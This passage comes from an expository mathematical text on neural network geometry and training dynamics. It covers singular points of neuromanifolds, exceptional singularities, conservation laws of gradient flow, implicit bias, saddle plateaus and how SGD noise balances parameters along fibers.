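The learning coefficient describes parameter space around a fiber. Several papers instead study the neuromanifold, the set of functions an architecture can compute, and argue that its singular points bias training toward smaller networks.

The argument is easiest to make precise for polynomial activations, because a finite list of coefficients then specifies each function. The *tangent space* at a function consists of the directions that satisfy, to first order, every polynomial equation that holds on the whole neuromanifold. A function is a *singular point* if its tangent space has more dimensions than the neuromanifold. The tangent space includes every direction in which a small parameter change, starting from any point of the fiber, can move the function. A function can therefore be singular because parameter changes at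 different points of its fiber move it in different directions.

Singular functions, singular points of fibers, and parameter vectors where the derivative of the realization map loses rank are three different things. The derivative loses rank at every singular point of a fiber, because the fiber is smooth wherever the rank is at its maximum. No other implication holds among the three, as these examples show.

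| Network and parameters | Fiber singular there? | Derivative loses rank? | Function singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $uvx$ at $u=v=0$ | yes | yes | no |
| $ba^2x^2$ at $a=0,\ b=1$ | no | yes | no |
| Convolutional network computing $x_2+x_2^2$ | no | no | yes |

In the first two rows, the neuromanifold is a straight line, which has no singular points. The network in the last row slides a filter $(a,b)$ across three inputs, applies $\sigma(z)=z+z^2$ and combines the results with a second filter $(c,d)$:

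$$f(x)=c\,\sigma(ax_1+bx_2)+d\,\sigma(ax_2+bx_3).$$

Only the parameter vectors $(a,b,c,d)=(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ compute $\sigma(x_2)$. Small changes to either vector can move the function in four independent directions, but the two sets of directions together span six dimensions. The neuromanifold has only four dimensions, so $\sigma(x_2)$ is a singular point where two smooth sheets cross.

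In singular learning theory, "singular" has a broader meaning. As Kohn and colleagues point out, a parameter vector is singular in this sense whenever the rank is below the number of parameters. In an architecture with rescaling symmetries, this includes every parameter vector.

### Linear networks with a bottleneck

Suppose a linear network has $p$ inputs, $q$ outputs and a narrowest hidden layer of width $r$, with $r$ smaller than both $p$ and $q$. Its neuromanifold is the set of $q\times p$ matrices of rank at most $r$, known as a *determinantal variety*.

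A linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs can represent exactly the $2\times2$ matrices with determinant zero, which form a three-dimensional cone in a four-dimensional space. The derivative of the determinant $m_{11}m_{22}-m_{12}m_{21}$ is $(m_{22},-m_{21},-m_{12},m_{11})$, which vanishes only at the zero matrix. The zero matrix, at the tip of the cone, is therefore the only singular point. It is also the only function the network can represent without its hidden unit.

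The same reasoning works for any $r$. A matrix has rank at most $r$ when all its $(r+1)\times(r+1)$ subdeterminants are zero. The derivatives of these subdeterminants with respect to the matrix entries are, up to sign, $r\times r$ subdeterminants, which all vanish if the rank is below $r$. The equations then impose no first-order constraint, so the tangent space has the full dimension $pq$. With ten inputs, ten outputs and $r=3$, the neuromanifold has dimension $3(10+10-3)=51$, but the tangent space at a matrix of rank 2 has dimension 100. The singular functions are exactly those that a network with a narrower bottleneck can compute.

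This match holds only if the network has a bottleneck, meaning a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output. Otherwise, the network can compute every matrix and the neuromanifold is a flat space. Low-rank functions still need fewer hidden units, but none of them is singular.

### Subnetworks of polynomial networks

Shahverdi and colleagues prove a similar result for deep polynomial networks without biases. They define a *subnetwork* as a parameter vector in which some hidden units have zero outgoing weights, so that those units can be removed. Its function is a singular point of the neuromanifold under three conditions:

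- The activation polynomial has more nonzero coefficients than the neuromanifold has dimensions.
- Every hidden layer keeps at least one unit.
- At least one removed unit is in a layer whose preceding layer keeps no more units than any layer before it, including the input. This always holds for a unit in the first hidden layer.

The proof uses the weights that become free when a unit is removed. For example, when $v_2=0$, the network $v_1\sigma(w_1x)+v_2\sigma(w_2x)$ computes the same function for every $w_2$. Raising $v_2$ slightly from zero adds a small multiple of $\sigma(w_2x)$, so the tangent space at this function contains the direction $\sigma(w_2x)$ for every $w_2$. If $\sigma(z)=z+z^2+z^3+z^4+z^5$, these directions span five dimensions. The network has only four parameters, so its neuromanifold has dimension at most four and $v_1\sigma(w_1x)$ is singular.

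The condition on the coefficients is strict. If the neuromanifold has 1,000 dimensions, the activation needs at least 1,001 terms. Shahverdi and colleagues sketch how polynomial approximation might extend the result to other smooth activations, but leave the proof for later work. Their theorem also doesn't establish that every singular function comes from a subnetwork. They verified this directly for one small network with a cubic activation and left the general case open.

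### From singular functions to a training bias

Trained networks often work nearly as well after many of their units or weights have gone. Shahverdi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of this tendency, which rests on three claims:

1. Subnetworks compute singular functions.
2. For a non-negligible share of datasets, some subnetworks are stationary points of the training loss.
3. Noisy training is attracted to stationary points.

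For the claim about stationary points, they assume squared error, an activation with $\sigma(0)=0$, and that all incoming and outgoing weights of the removed units are zero. Such a unit contributes $v\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ to the next layer. The derivative of this term with respect to $v$ is $\sigma(0)=0$, and the derivative with respect to $w$ is $v\,\sigma'(0)\,x=0$. The loss gradient with respect to the unit's weights is therefore zero, so every stationary point of the smaller network is also a stationary point of the larger one.

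Counting dimensions shows why this affects more than a few exceptional datasets. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and the activation $z^2$. Each output is a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables with five coefficients, so the functions lie in a 10-dimensional space. With enough data, training minimizes the distance to a target in this space. The network has 12 weights and four rescaling directions, and its neuromanifold has dimension 8. At a typical parameter vector, the loss is stationary only if the difference between the target and the function is perpendicular to all eight directions of change, which leaves a two-dimensional set of targets.

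Removing one unit from the second hidden layer leaves functions of the form $(c_1Q^2, c_2Q^2)$ for a quadratic polynomial $Q$, which form a four-dimensional set. If the removed unit's weights are all zero, the rank of the derivative is typically also 4, so the loss is stationary for a six-dimensional set of targets. Since $4+6=10$, these sets together fill a region of positive volume. Shahverdi and colleagues call a set of parameters with this property *critically exposed*.

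The count depends on the rank of the derivative and doesn't use singular functions. For $f(x)=uvx$, the origin $u=v=0$ is a stationary point of the loss for every target, although the neuromanifold is a line, which has no singular points.

Their results on convolutional networks show that singular functions aren't sufficient either. The networks have a single channel and a generic polynomial activation of high degree with $\sigma(0)=0$. Apart from the zero function, the singular functions all come from subnetworks, whose filters have zeros at one end. The set of functions crosses itself at these points, as it does at $\sigma(x_2)$ in the earlier example. But the derivative has full rank at every parameter vector that doesn't give the zero function, so the dimensions never add up to that of the whole space. So no lower-dimensional algebraic set of parameters that avoids the zero function is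 critically exposed.

Shahverdi and colleagues connect this to a 2020 study by Blumenfeld and colleagues, in which convolutional networks learned well even when almost all their weights started at zero. But the theorem doesn't cover commonly used convolutional networks, because they have many channels in each layer. A channel whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, for the same reason as a unit in a fully connected network.

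The least secure claim is that training is attracted to these points. The geometric results show only that training could stop there, because the theorem doesn't distinguish saddles from minima. With the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, for example, the origin is a saddle that gradient flow reaches only from the line $v=-u$. From any other starting point, it moves toward a solution with $uv=1$, which uses the hidden unit. Shahverdi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and refer to work on stochastic gradient descent, where noise can make some saddles attractive.

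Kohn and colleagues instead argue from the rank of the derivative. They use their result, mentioned earlier, that only inactive or redundant units lower the rank when the activation is a high power $z^r$. Any other loss of rank would require a linear relation among the polynomials $p_i^r$ and $p_i^{r-1}h_i$, where $p_i$ is the input to unit $i$ of the last hidden layer and $h_i$ is a first-order change in it. Mason's theorem, a polynomial version of the *abc* conjecture from number theory, rules out such relations when $r$ is large, except those that come from rescaling.

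They then argue that lower rank implies a bias, partly because the gradient has no component along parameter directions that leave the function unchanged to first order. This can explain why training would be slow to leave a subnetwork, but not why it would approach one. Their other reason is the Bayesian preference for a small learning coefficient, which a difference in loss can outweigh.

### Singular functions that need every unit

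*Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) shows that singular functions don't always come from smaller networks. The paper covers networks with power activations and no biases, and allows complex weights. A parameter vector is *full* if every weight matrix has maximal rank, every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. An *exceptional singularity* is a singular function that the network can compute with full parameters, but can't compute or approximate arbitrarily well with parameters that aren't full.

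For fully connected networks that have full parameters, Graziani proves that at least one of three things must happen at an exceptional singularity:

- The derivative loses rank at some parameter vector in the fiber.
- The fiber is disconnected, even after identifying parameters that differ only by permutation and rescaling.
- Some functions converge to the singular function while their parameters, even after rescaling, go to infinity.

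Two hidden units with the activation $z^3$ illustrate how parameters can escape to infinity. They can compute $\tfrac1t\big((x+ty)^3-x^3\big)$, which approaches $3x^2y$ as $t$ goes to zero, while the outgoing weights $1/t$ and $-1/t$ grow without limit. (The limit isn't itself an exceptional singularity, because two units can't compute it.)

If none of the three happens, the set of functions is smooth at that point. If the rank is full, the parameters near each point of the fiber produce a smooth sheet of functions. Sheets from neighboring points coincide, so a connected fiber produces only one sheet. Since no parameters escape to infinity, no other sheet can reach the function. A disconnected fiber may produce more than one sheet, but it doesn't always cause a singularity, because the sheets may coincide.

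Graziani's smallest example is the quadratic network from the dimension count above, with two units in each layer. It computes the pair of outputs

$$\big((x^2+y^2)^2,\ (x^2-y^2)^2\big).$$

There are three ways to do this, up to permutation and rescaling. The table gives the inputs to the hidden units before squaring, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the squared outputs of the second hidden layer.

| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Outputs |
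|---|---|---|
| $x,\ y$ | $x^2+y^2,\ x^2-y^2$ | $s_1,\ s_2$ |
| $x+y,\ x-y$ | $x^2+y^2,\ 2xy$ | $s_1,\ s_1-s_2$ |
| $x+iy,\ x-iy$ | $x^2-y^2,\ xy$ | $s_1+4s_2,\ s_1$ |

The second row works because $(x^2+y^2)^2-(2xy)^2=(x^2-y^2)^2$. The third row needs complex weights, so an ordinary network has only the first two.

All three solutions use every unit, and the derivative has its maximum rank of 8 at each of them. The singularity is visible only when the solutions are compared. Near the first solution, the second output can change only by a combination of $(x^2+y^2)^2$ and $(x^2-y^2)q$, where $q$ is any quadratic polynomial, so the coefficients of $x^3y$ and $xy^3$ in the change always sum to zero. Near the second solution, adding a small multiple of $x^2+y^2$ to the hidden input $2xy$ changes the second output in the direction $-4x^3y-4xy^3$, whose coefficients sum to $-8$. The tangent space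 therefore has at least nine dimensions, one more than the neuromanifold.

No smaller network of this kind can compute the function, because the function's two outputs aren't proportional to each other. If any of the three weight matrices had rank below 2, the outputs would be proportional, and so would the outputs of any limit of such networks.

Graziani verified by exact computation that 19 architectures with two consecutive quadratic layers have exceptional singularities. For layers of width $m$ between 2 and 7, the tangent space had at least $5m-8$ extra dimensions. The construction relies on one square being the difference of two others, and a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out the analogous identity for higher powers. Other mechanisms can still produce exceptional singularities for higher powers, as in a network with three inputs, a single hidden layer of 14 units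 and the activation $z^8$. Graziani conjectures that, for any given widths, exceptional singularities disappear once all the activation degrees are high enough, provided the architecture has no superfluous layers.

Graziani leaves open whether exceptional singularities are critically exposed. Counting dimensions shows that they are not in the two-unit example, or in any other example where the derivative has full rank. In the two-unit network, the singular functions form a set of at most seven dimensions, and each parameter vector where the derivative has rank 8 is stationary for a two-dimensional set of targets. Together, these targets form a set of at most nine dimensions, which has no volume in the 10-dimensional space.

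### Learning coefficients at singular functions

We saw earlier that a crossing doesn't affect the learning coefficient if the derivative has full rank throughout the fiber. In a follow-up note, Graziani applies this to the exceptional singularity in the two-unit network, where $\lambda=4$ and $m=1$, the same as at a typical function. Graziani also proves that an exceptional singularity can lower $\lambda$ only if the derivative loses rank at a parameter vector in the allowed region. Parameters that escape to infinity have no effect because this region is bounded.

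For a function $(c_1Q^2,c_2Q^2)$ of the smaller network with a typical $Q$, both units of the second hidden layer can receive multiples of $Q$. The parameters for which they do form a seven-dimensional piece of the fiber in the 12-dimensional parameter space, so $\lambda\le\tfrac52$. If the target is such a function, a Bayesian learner's expected generalization error is at most about $2.5/n$, compared with $4/n$ for the exceptional function.

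The claimed simplicity bias therefore holds up only where it depends on redundant parameters. Removing units can lower the rank of the derivative, which creates stationary points for many targets and often reduces the learning coefficient. Singular points of the neuromanifold have neither effect unless the rank also drops, so they don't by themselves explain a preference for smaller networks. Even where the rank drops, the geometry doesn't determine how often training reaches those parameters or stays near them.

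## What gradient flow conserves and where it slows

Gradient flow can move two parameter vectors in the same fiber at different speeds and even take them to different functions. The network $f(x)=uvx$ shows both effects. Write its loss as $\ell(w)$ with $w=uv$. Gradient flow is then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-v\,\ell'(w),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-u\,\ell'(w).$$

Both $u^2$ and $v^2$ therefore change at the rate $-2uv\,\ell'(w)$, so their difference $c=u^2-v^2$ stays constant. This is a *conservation law*, because it holds whatever the dataset. The product changes at the rate $-(u^2+v^2)\,\ell'(w)$, and $(u^2+v^2)^2=(u^2-v^2)^2+4u^2v^2$, so

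$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sqrt{c^2+4w^2}\;\ell'(w).$$

The path of $w$ depends on the starting point only through the initial $w$ and the constant $c$. The table compares two starting points in the fiber of $w=0.01$, with the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$.

| Start $(u,v)$ | $c$ | Time to $w=0.5$ | Time to $w=0.99$ | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ | 0 | 2.30 | 4.60 | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| $(2,\ 0.005)$ | 4.00 | 0.17 | 1.06 | $(2.06,\ 0.49)$ |

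The second network initially learns 200 times as fast. Its $w$ rises quickly and then levels off, while the first network's learning curve is S-shaped, with a slow start. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that only one point with positive $u$ and $v$ satisfies both $uv=1$ and $u^2-v^2=c$, so the value of $c$ also determines the end point.

If the target is $w=-1$, the two starting points lead to different functions. From $(0.1,0.1)$, $u$ and $v$ stay equal, so their product can't become negative, and the network approaches the zero function. From $(2,0.005)$, $v$ passes through zero and the network reaches the target.

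### Balance between layers

The same calculation works for two consecutive linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Gradient flow keeps every entry of

$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$$

constant. A ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ has the law

$$\|w\|^2+b^2-\|v\|^2=\text{constant}.$$

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, used these laws to explain why layers stay balanced without any penalty on their weights. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights both start with norm at most 0.01, their squared norms never differ by more than 0.0001. When the incoming norm reaches 3, the outgoing norm is within 0.00002 of 3.

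Each conservation law depends on the underlying symmetry. For a unit with activation $z^r$, gradient flow conserves $\|w\|^2+b^2-r\|v\|^2$. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that deep networks with these activations have no other independent conservation laws near a typical parameter vector, provided that permutation and rescaling account for the fiber up to finitely many copies. They know of no earlier complete list of conservation laws for a deep architecture.

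These laws are exact only for gradient flow. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $c$ by $1-\eta^2\ell'(w)^2$, so small errors build up over many steps, and the noise of SGD can make $c$ decay further. To test the laws in practice, Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer, character-level language model for 20,000 steps of plain SGD. In theory, $W_Q^\top W_Q-W_K^\top W_K$ stays constant for each attention head. This difference drifted much less than the corresponding sum, which is not conserved. The law for the value and output matrices held less reliably, and in two layers the difference drifted less than the sum only for the first 5,000 steps.

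### How the starting point selects a function

When many functions fit the data, the constants can determine which one training finds. The standard example is the *diagonal linear network*, which has one copy of the $uv$ network for each input coordinate:

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_iv_ix_i.$$

It can compute only linear functions, with weights $w_i=u_iv_i$. Each coordinate has its own constant $c_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and follows the earlier equation for $dw/dt$.

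Suppose every coordinate starts at $(u_i,v_i)=(a,0)$. The network computes the zero function for every $a$, so changing $a$ only moves the starting point along a fiber. Let the only training example be the input $(1,2)$ with label 2. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=2$ fit it, and gradient flow under squared error converges to the following ones.

| Initial $u_i$ | Final $(w_1,w_2)$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | $(0.400,\ 0.800)$ |
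| 1 | $(0.342,\ 0.829)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.049,\ 0.975)$ |
| 0.01 | $(0.005,\ 0.998)$ |

The large start leads to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, $(0.4,0.8)$. The small start leads close to $(0,1)$, which has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses only one input.

The difference follows from the equation for $dw/dt$. If $c$ is much larger than the weights, the factor $\sqrt{c^2+4w_i^2}$ is nearly the same for every coordinate, and the network learns like ordinary linear regression. If $c$ is small, the factor is about $2|w_i|$, so a weight grows faster the larger it already is. The second weight has the larger gradient, so it becomes larger than the first early in training and fits the example almost alone.

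Dividing the equation by the square root and integrating makes this precise. The quantity $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2w_i/c)$ changes at the rate $-\partial\ell/\partial w_i$. Under squared error, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the vector of these quantities is too. This is exactly the condition for the final weights to minimize

$$\sum_i\phi_c(w_i),\qquad \phi_c'(w)=\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2w/c),$$

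among all weights that fit the data. The penalty $\phi_c(w)$ is close to $w^2/2c$ when $|w|$ is much smaller than $c$, which favors a small Euclidean norm. As $c$ goes to zero, it behaves like $\tfrac12|w|\log(1/c)$, which favors a small sum of absolute values and often makes the solution sparse. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) established this result in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. They wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, which is the same network in rotated and rescaled coordinates.

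The sparse limit can require extremely small initial weights. If the training input is $(1,1.1)$ with label 1.1, the sparsest fit is again $(0,1)$. But starting from $u_i=0.01$ now gives roughly $(0.29,0.74)$, and $u_i$ must start near $4\times10^{-13}$ to bring $w_1$ down to 0.005. The two inputs are almost equally useful, so the second weight must grow for a very long time to get far enough ahead of the first.

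The argument also depends on the diagonal network's function being linear in the $w_i$ and on the constants determining how fast each $w_i$ moves. With full weight matrices, conservation laws may leave part of the motion undetermined.

### Symmetries that give no conservation law

Noether's theorem derives a conservation law from every continuous symmetry of a mechanical system that obeys a least-action principle. Gradient flow isn't such a system, and its relation between symmetries and conservation laws holds in only one direction.

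Nguyen and Montúfar explain this by comparing directions in parameter space. If a function $h$ stays constant during training on every dataset, its gradient $\nabla h$ must be perpendicular to the loss gradient of every possible training example. Moving the parameters along $\nabla h$ therefore leaves every loss unchanged, so this motion is a symmetry of the loss, at least over small distances. Every smooth conservation law thus yields a symmetry. This partly answers a question that Zhao and colleagues had listed as open, whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. Each comes from some symmetry, but not necessarily a known one.

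In the other direction, a continuous symmetry gives a velocity at each parameter vector, and this velocity is also perpendicular to every loss gradient. To obtain a conservation law from it, we need a function $h$ whose gradient equals the velocity. For $f(x)=uvx$, rescaling has the velocity $(u,-v)$, which is the gradient of $\tfrac12(u^2-v^2)$. In general, such an $h$ exists near a point only if the velocity field $\chi$ satisfies

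$$\frac{\partial\chi_i}{\partial\theta_j}=\frac{\partial\chi_j}{\partial\theta_i}$$

for every pair of parameters, because the mixed second derivatives of $h$ must agree.

The linear network $f(x)=UV^\top x$ with $2\times2$ matrices has a symmetry that fails this test. Its functional symmetries are $(U,V)\mapsto(US,\,VS^{-\top})$ for invertible $S$, which gives four independent directions. Two each rescale one hidden unit, a third stretches the hidden layer along its diagonals, and the fourth rotates it. Gradient flow conserves the entries of $U^\top U-V^\top V$. This matrix is symmetric, so only three of its entries are independent, and they correspond to the two rescalings and the stretch but not to the rotation.

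The rotation turns the pair $(U_{11},U_{12})$ with velocity $(U_{12},-U_{11})$. No function $h$ has this velocity as its gradient. If one did, the derivative of the first component with respect to $U_{12}$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $U_{11}$, but the first is 1 and the second is $-1$. Also, such an $h$ would increase all the way along the rotation, which is impossible because a full turn brings the parameters, and therefore $h$, back to their starting values.

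Nguyen and Montúfar rule out a less obvious fourth law with a theorem that counts directions. If single examples can push the parameters in $r$ independent directions, the number of independent symmetries is the number of parameters minus $r$, here $8-4=4$. Switching repeatedly between datasets can also move the parameters in directions in which no single gradient points, much as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space by steering forward and backward. In this network, switching adds one direction, for a total of five, which leaves only $8-5=3$ conservation laws.

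Because one law is missing, the other three don't fully determine where training ends. If the target is $f(x)=x$, they determine the singular values of the final $U$ and $V$, but not the orientation of these matrices. For example, if $U^\top U-V^\top V$ starts as the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0, the singular values of $U$ end at about 1.82 and 1. Multiplying both final matrices on the left by any orthogonal matrix gives another solution that satisfies the same laws. The orientation can affect how fast the function responds to new data, so the laws don't always reduce training to an equation for the function alone, although they did for $f(x)=uvx$.

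The gap between the number of symmetry directions and the number of conservation laws widens with the size of the layer. The query and key matrices of an ordinary attention head of width 64 have 4,096 symmetry directions but only 2,080 conservation laws. The difference of 2,016 is the number of independent rotations in 64 dimensions.

### Laws that hold in part of parameter space

ReLU networks have additional continuous symmetries in some regions, and the same test separates those that give laws from those that don't. Suppose several second-layer units act linearly because all their incoming weights and biases are positive. For any two of them, $i$ and $j$, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that gradient flow conserves

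$$v_i\cdot v_j-w_i\cdot w_j-b_ib_j.$$

For $i=j$, this is the ordinary balance law. The laws for $i \neq j$ are new, and a group of $k$ linear units has $k(k-1)/2$ of them. They stop holding once training makes one of the weights or biases negative and a unit no longer acts linearly.

Shifting a hidden first-layer kink gives no such conservation law. The shift raises the first-layer bias by $t$ and lowers the second-layer bias by $pt$, where $p$ is the weight between the two units. If a function $h$ had the velocity of this shift as its gradient, its derivative would be $-p$ with respect to the second-layer bias and 0 with respect to $p$. Its mixed second derivative in these two variables would then be $-1$ in one order and 0 in the other, so no such $h$ exists.

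### Sets that training cannot leave

Permutations and sign flips are discrete, so they have no velocity and give no conservation law, but they still constrain training. In *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, Yang and Ziyin (2025) prove that if a discrete symmetry leaves a parameter vector unchanged, it also leaves the loss gradient there unchanged.

If two hidden units have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping them changes nothing, so their gradients are equal and they stay identical throughout training. Similarly, if a tanh unit's weights and bias are all zero, the sign flip leaves them unchanged, so their gradient must equal its own negative. The gradient is therefore zero, and theIunit's parameters stay at zero. Both arguments hold for the loss on any batch and for steps of any size, so random batches in SGD don't separate identical units or move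 a unit's parameters away from zero. A network whose 100 hidden units all start identical can never compute more than a one-unit network can. Independent random initialization avoids the problem with probability one.

Conservation laws confine training to sets that depend on the starting point. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output, if $v^2$ is initially larger than $\|w\|^2+b^2$ for some unit, the difference stays constant, so $v$ can never reach zero or change sign. If every unit starts this way with a positive $v$, and the output has no bias, the network can never produce a negative output. *Topological Obstruction to the Training of Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) studies how these sets can split into pieces that training cannot move between.

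For one unit, the invariant set $\|w\|^2+b^2-\|v\|^2=c$ is a smooth surface unless $c=0$, when it is a cone with all the unit's weights equal to zero at the tip. Gegenfurtner and colleagues credit *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) with showing that singularities of the invariant sets correspond to submodels, which are smaller networks. Gradient flow can approach the tip of the cone but can't reach it in finite time. The network that started at $(0.1,0.1)$ with target $-1$ approached such a point.

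### Stationary points inherited from narrower networks

A wide network also has stationary points that come from a narrower network and have no silent units. Take a stationary point of the narrow network and replace a hidden unit that has outgoing weights $v$ with two copies that have outgoing weights $\alpha v$ and $(1-\alpha)v$. The function doesn't change. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weights is the same as for the original unit, and the gradient for its incoming weights is $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$ times the original one. Both are zero because the original point is stationary. So every $\alpha$ gives a stationary point with the same loss, and these points form a line.

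*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to deep networks. The *embedding principle* states that a network's loss landscape contains all the stationary points of every narrower version, and that each point represents the same function in the wider network as in the narrower one. The flat sets that Şimşek and colleagues counted arise in this way.

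Fukumizu and Amari (2000), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out which of these points can trap training. Suppose the narrow network is at a strict local minimum, and move the incoming weights of the two copies apart by a small vector $\delta$, keeping their weighted average fixed. For one output and a smooth activation, the loss changes by approximately

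$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta^\top A\,\delta,\qquad A=\sum_k r_k\,v\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_k)\,x_kx_k^\top,$$

where $r_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example $k$, and each input includes a constant 1 for the bias. If $\delta^\top A\delta$ is positive for every nonzero $\delta$, the points with $0<\alpha<1$ are local minima and those with $\alpha<0$ or $\alpha>1$ are saddles. If it is always negative, the two ranges trade places. If it can have either sign, separating the copies in a suitable direction lowers the loss for every $\alpha$ other than 0 and 1.

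When the line contains both minima and saddles, noisy training can settle near the minima, drift along the line at almost constant loss, and escape when it reaches the saddles. The learning curve then has a long *plateau* with little progress, followed by a rapid drop. Extra width turns a local minimum of the narrow network into a line that may contain saddles, but training still has to reach one to escape.

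### How long a plateau lasts

Plateaus also occur without noise when training starts near a saddle. If the network $f(x)=uvx$ starts at $u=v=\epsilon$ with target 1, $w=uv$ takes a time of about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to reach 0.5. This time is 4.6 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 6.9 for $\epsilon=0.001$, and the loss barely changes for most of it.

A network with several units can have several plateaus. Suppose a diagonal network with two inputs has the loss $\tfrac12(w_1-2)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, and both coordinates start at $(0.001,0)$. The first weight reaches half its target at time 4.0 and the second at time 7.6. The loss begins at 2.5, stays near 0.5 while only the first weight has been learned, and then falls to zero. During the plateau near 0.5, the network is close to a saddle that uses only one unit. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves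 that gradient flow jumps from saddle to saddle as the initial weights go to zero. The small initial weights that favor sparse solutions therefore also cause the long plateaus.

Depth can make the slowdown much worse. For $f(x)=u_1u_2u_3x$ with all three weights starting at $\epsilon$, the time to reach half the target is about $1/\epsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for the two-layer network. This is about 99 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 999 for $\epsilon=0.001$. The two-layer loss curves downward in one direction at the origin, so the distance from the saddle grows exponentially along it. In the three-layer network, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the weights initially grow only at a rate proportional to their square. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that deeper linear networks can generally have saddles with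 no direction of negative curvature, which can make escape by gradient descent harder.

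## How the noise of stochastic gradient descent acts along a fiber

Under gradient flow, the network $f(x)=uvx$ keeps its imbalance $c=u^2-v^2$ forever. SGD changes it. Suppose a step uses one example $(x,y)$ with squared error, and write $g=(uvx-y)x$ for the derivative of the example's loss with respect to $w=uv$. The step replaces $u$ by $u-\eta gv$ and $v$ by $v-\eta gu$. When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, which leaves

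$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

Every step with $0<\eta|g|<\sqrt2$ shrinks the imbalance, whatever the sign of $g$. The gradient is tangent to the hyperbola on which $c$ is constant, so a finite step along it leaves the hyperbola on the side where $|c|$ is smaller.

How far the imbalance shrinks depends on whether the per-example gradients go to zero. In the dataset from the first section, the input $x=1$ appears twice, labeled 0 and 2. The average loss is smallest at $w=1$, but the two examples still have gradients of $1$ and $-1$ there. With $\eta=0.01$, each step multiplies $c$ by about 0.9999, so $c$ halves roughly every 6,900 steps. A network that starts at $(2,\tfrac12)$ has $c=3.75$. After 50,000 steps, $c$ is below 0.03 and the network is close to $(1,1)$, apart from small fluctuations.

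If both labels are 1 instead, all gradients vanish once $w=1$, and $c$ stops changing. A full training run from $(2,\,0.005)$ with the same step size lowers $c$ by only about 0.1%, so balancing $u$ and $v$ requires persistent noise.

Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ independent examples divides the variance of the noise by $B$, so balancing takes $B$ times as many steps. With batches of 100, the half-life in the example is about 690,000 steps. This fits Nguyen and Montúfar's language-model experiment, in which the query-key imbalance drifted only slightly in 20,000 steps.

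### Sharpness along a fiber

For the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, every point of the hyperbola $uv=1$ is a minimum. The loss is flat along the hyperbola, and its curvature across it is

$$u^2+v^2.$$

The curvature is 2 at $(1,1)$, 4.25 at $(2,\tfrac12)$ and about 10,000 at $(100,\,0.01)$. The flattest point of the fiber is therefore where $u$ and $v$ are balanced, and in this network the noise of SGD moves the parameters toward it. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the step size times the curvature is below 2, so sharper points need smaller steps, as they did for the sampler in an earlier section.

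Many researchers have suggested that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones, where *sharpness* is the curvature at the minimum. Dinh and colleagues challenged this idea in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). They showed that rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions, so sharpness is a property of the parameter vector and not of the function. Sharpness could still correlate with generalization among trained networks, because training may reach only certain points of each fiber.

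One response is to divide out the symmetry and treat each orbit as a single point of a smaller space, the *quotient*. This requires a measure of distance that rescaling doesn't change. For positive $u$ and $v$, we can use $\log u$ and $\log v$ as coordinates, since rescaling raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. In these coordinates, the curvature across the fiber is 2 at every point of $uv=1$, so the sharpness is the same along the whole orbit.

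But more than one such measure of distance exists, and the choice affects how the sharpness of different functions compares. In logarithmic coordinates, the sharpness is 200 for the target $w=10$, a hundred times the value for $w=1$. With $w$ itself as the coordinate, the sharpness is 1 for both. Dividing out the symmetry makes sharpness well defined on each orbit but doesn't determine which of two functions is flatter. A fiber that contains several orbits can also still have several sharpness values. Ordinary curvature remains the relevant measure for predicting what SGD does, because SGD takes its steps in the original coordinates.

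### The noise equilibrium

The balancing of $u$ and $v$ is a special case of a result proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The result covers a broad class of continuous symmetries, those of the form $\theta\mapsto e^{sA}\theta$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix and $s$ is any number. Gradient flow conserves $C=\theta^\top A\theta$. For $f(x)=uvx$, $A$ is diagonal with entries $1$ and $-1$, so $C=u^2-v^2$.

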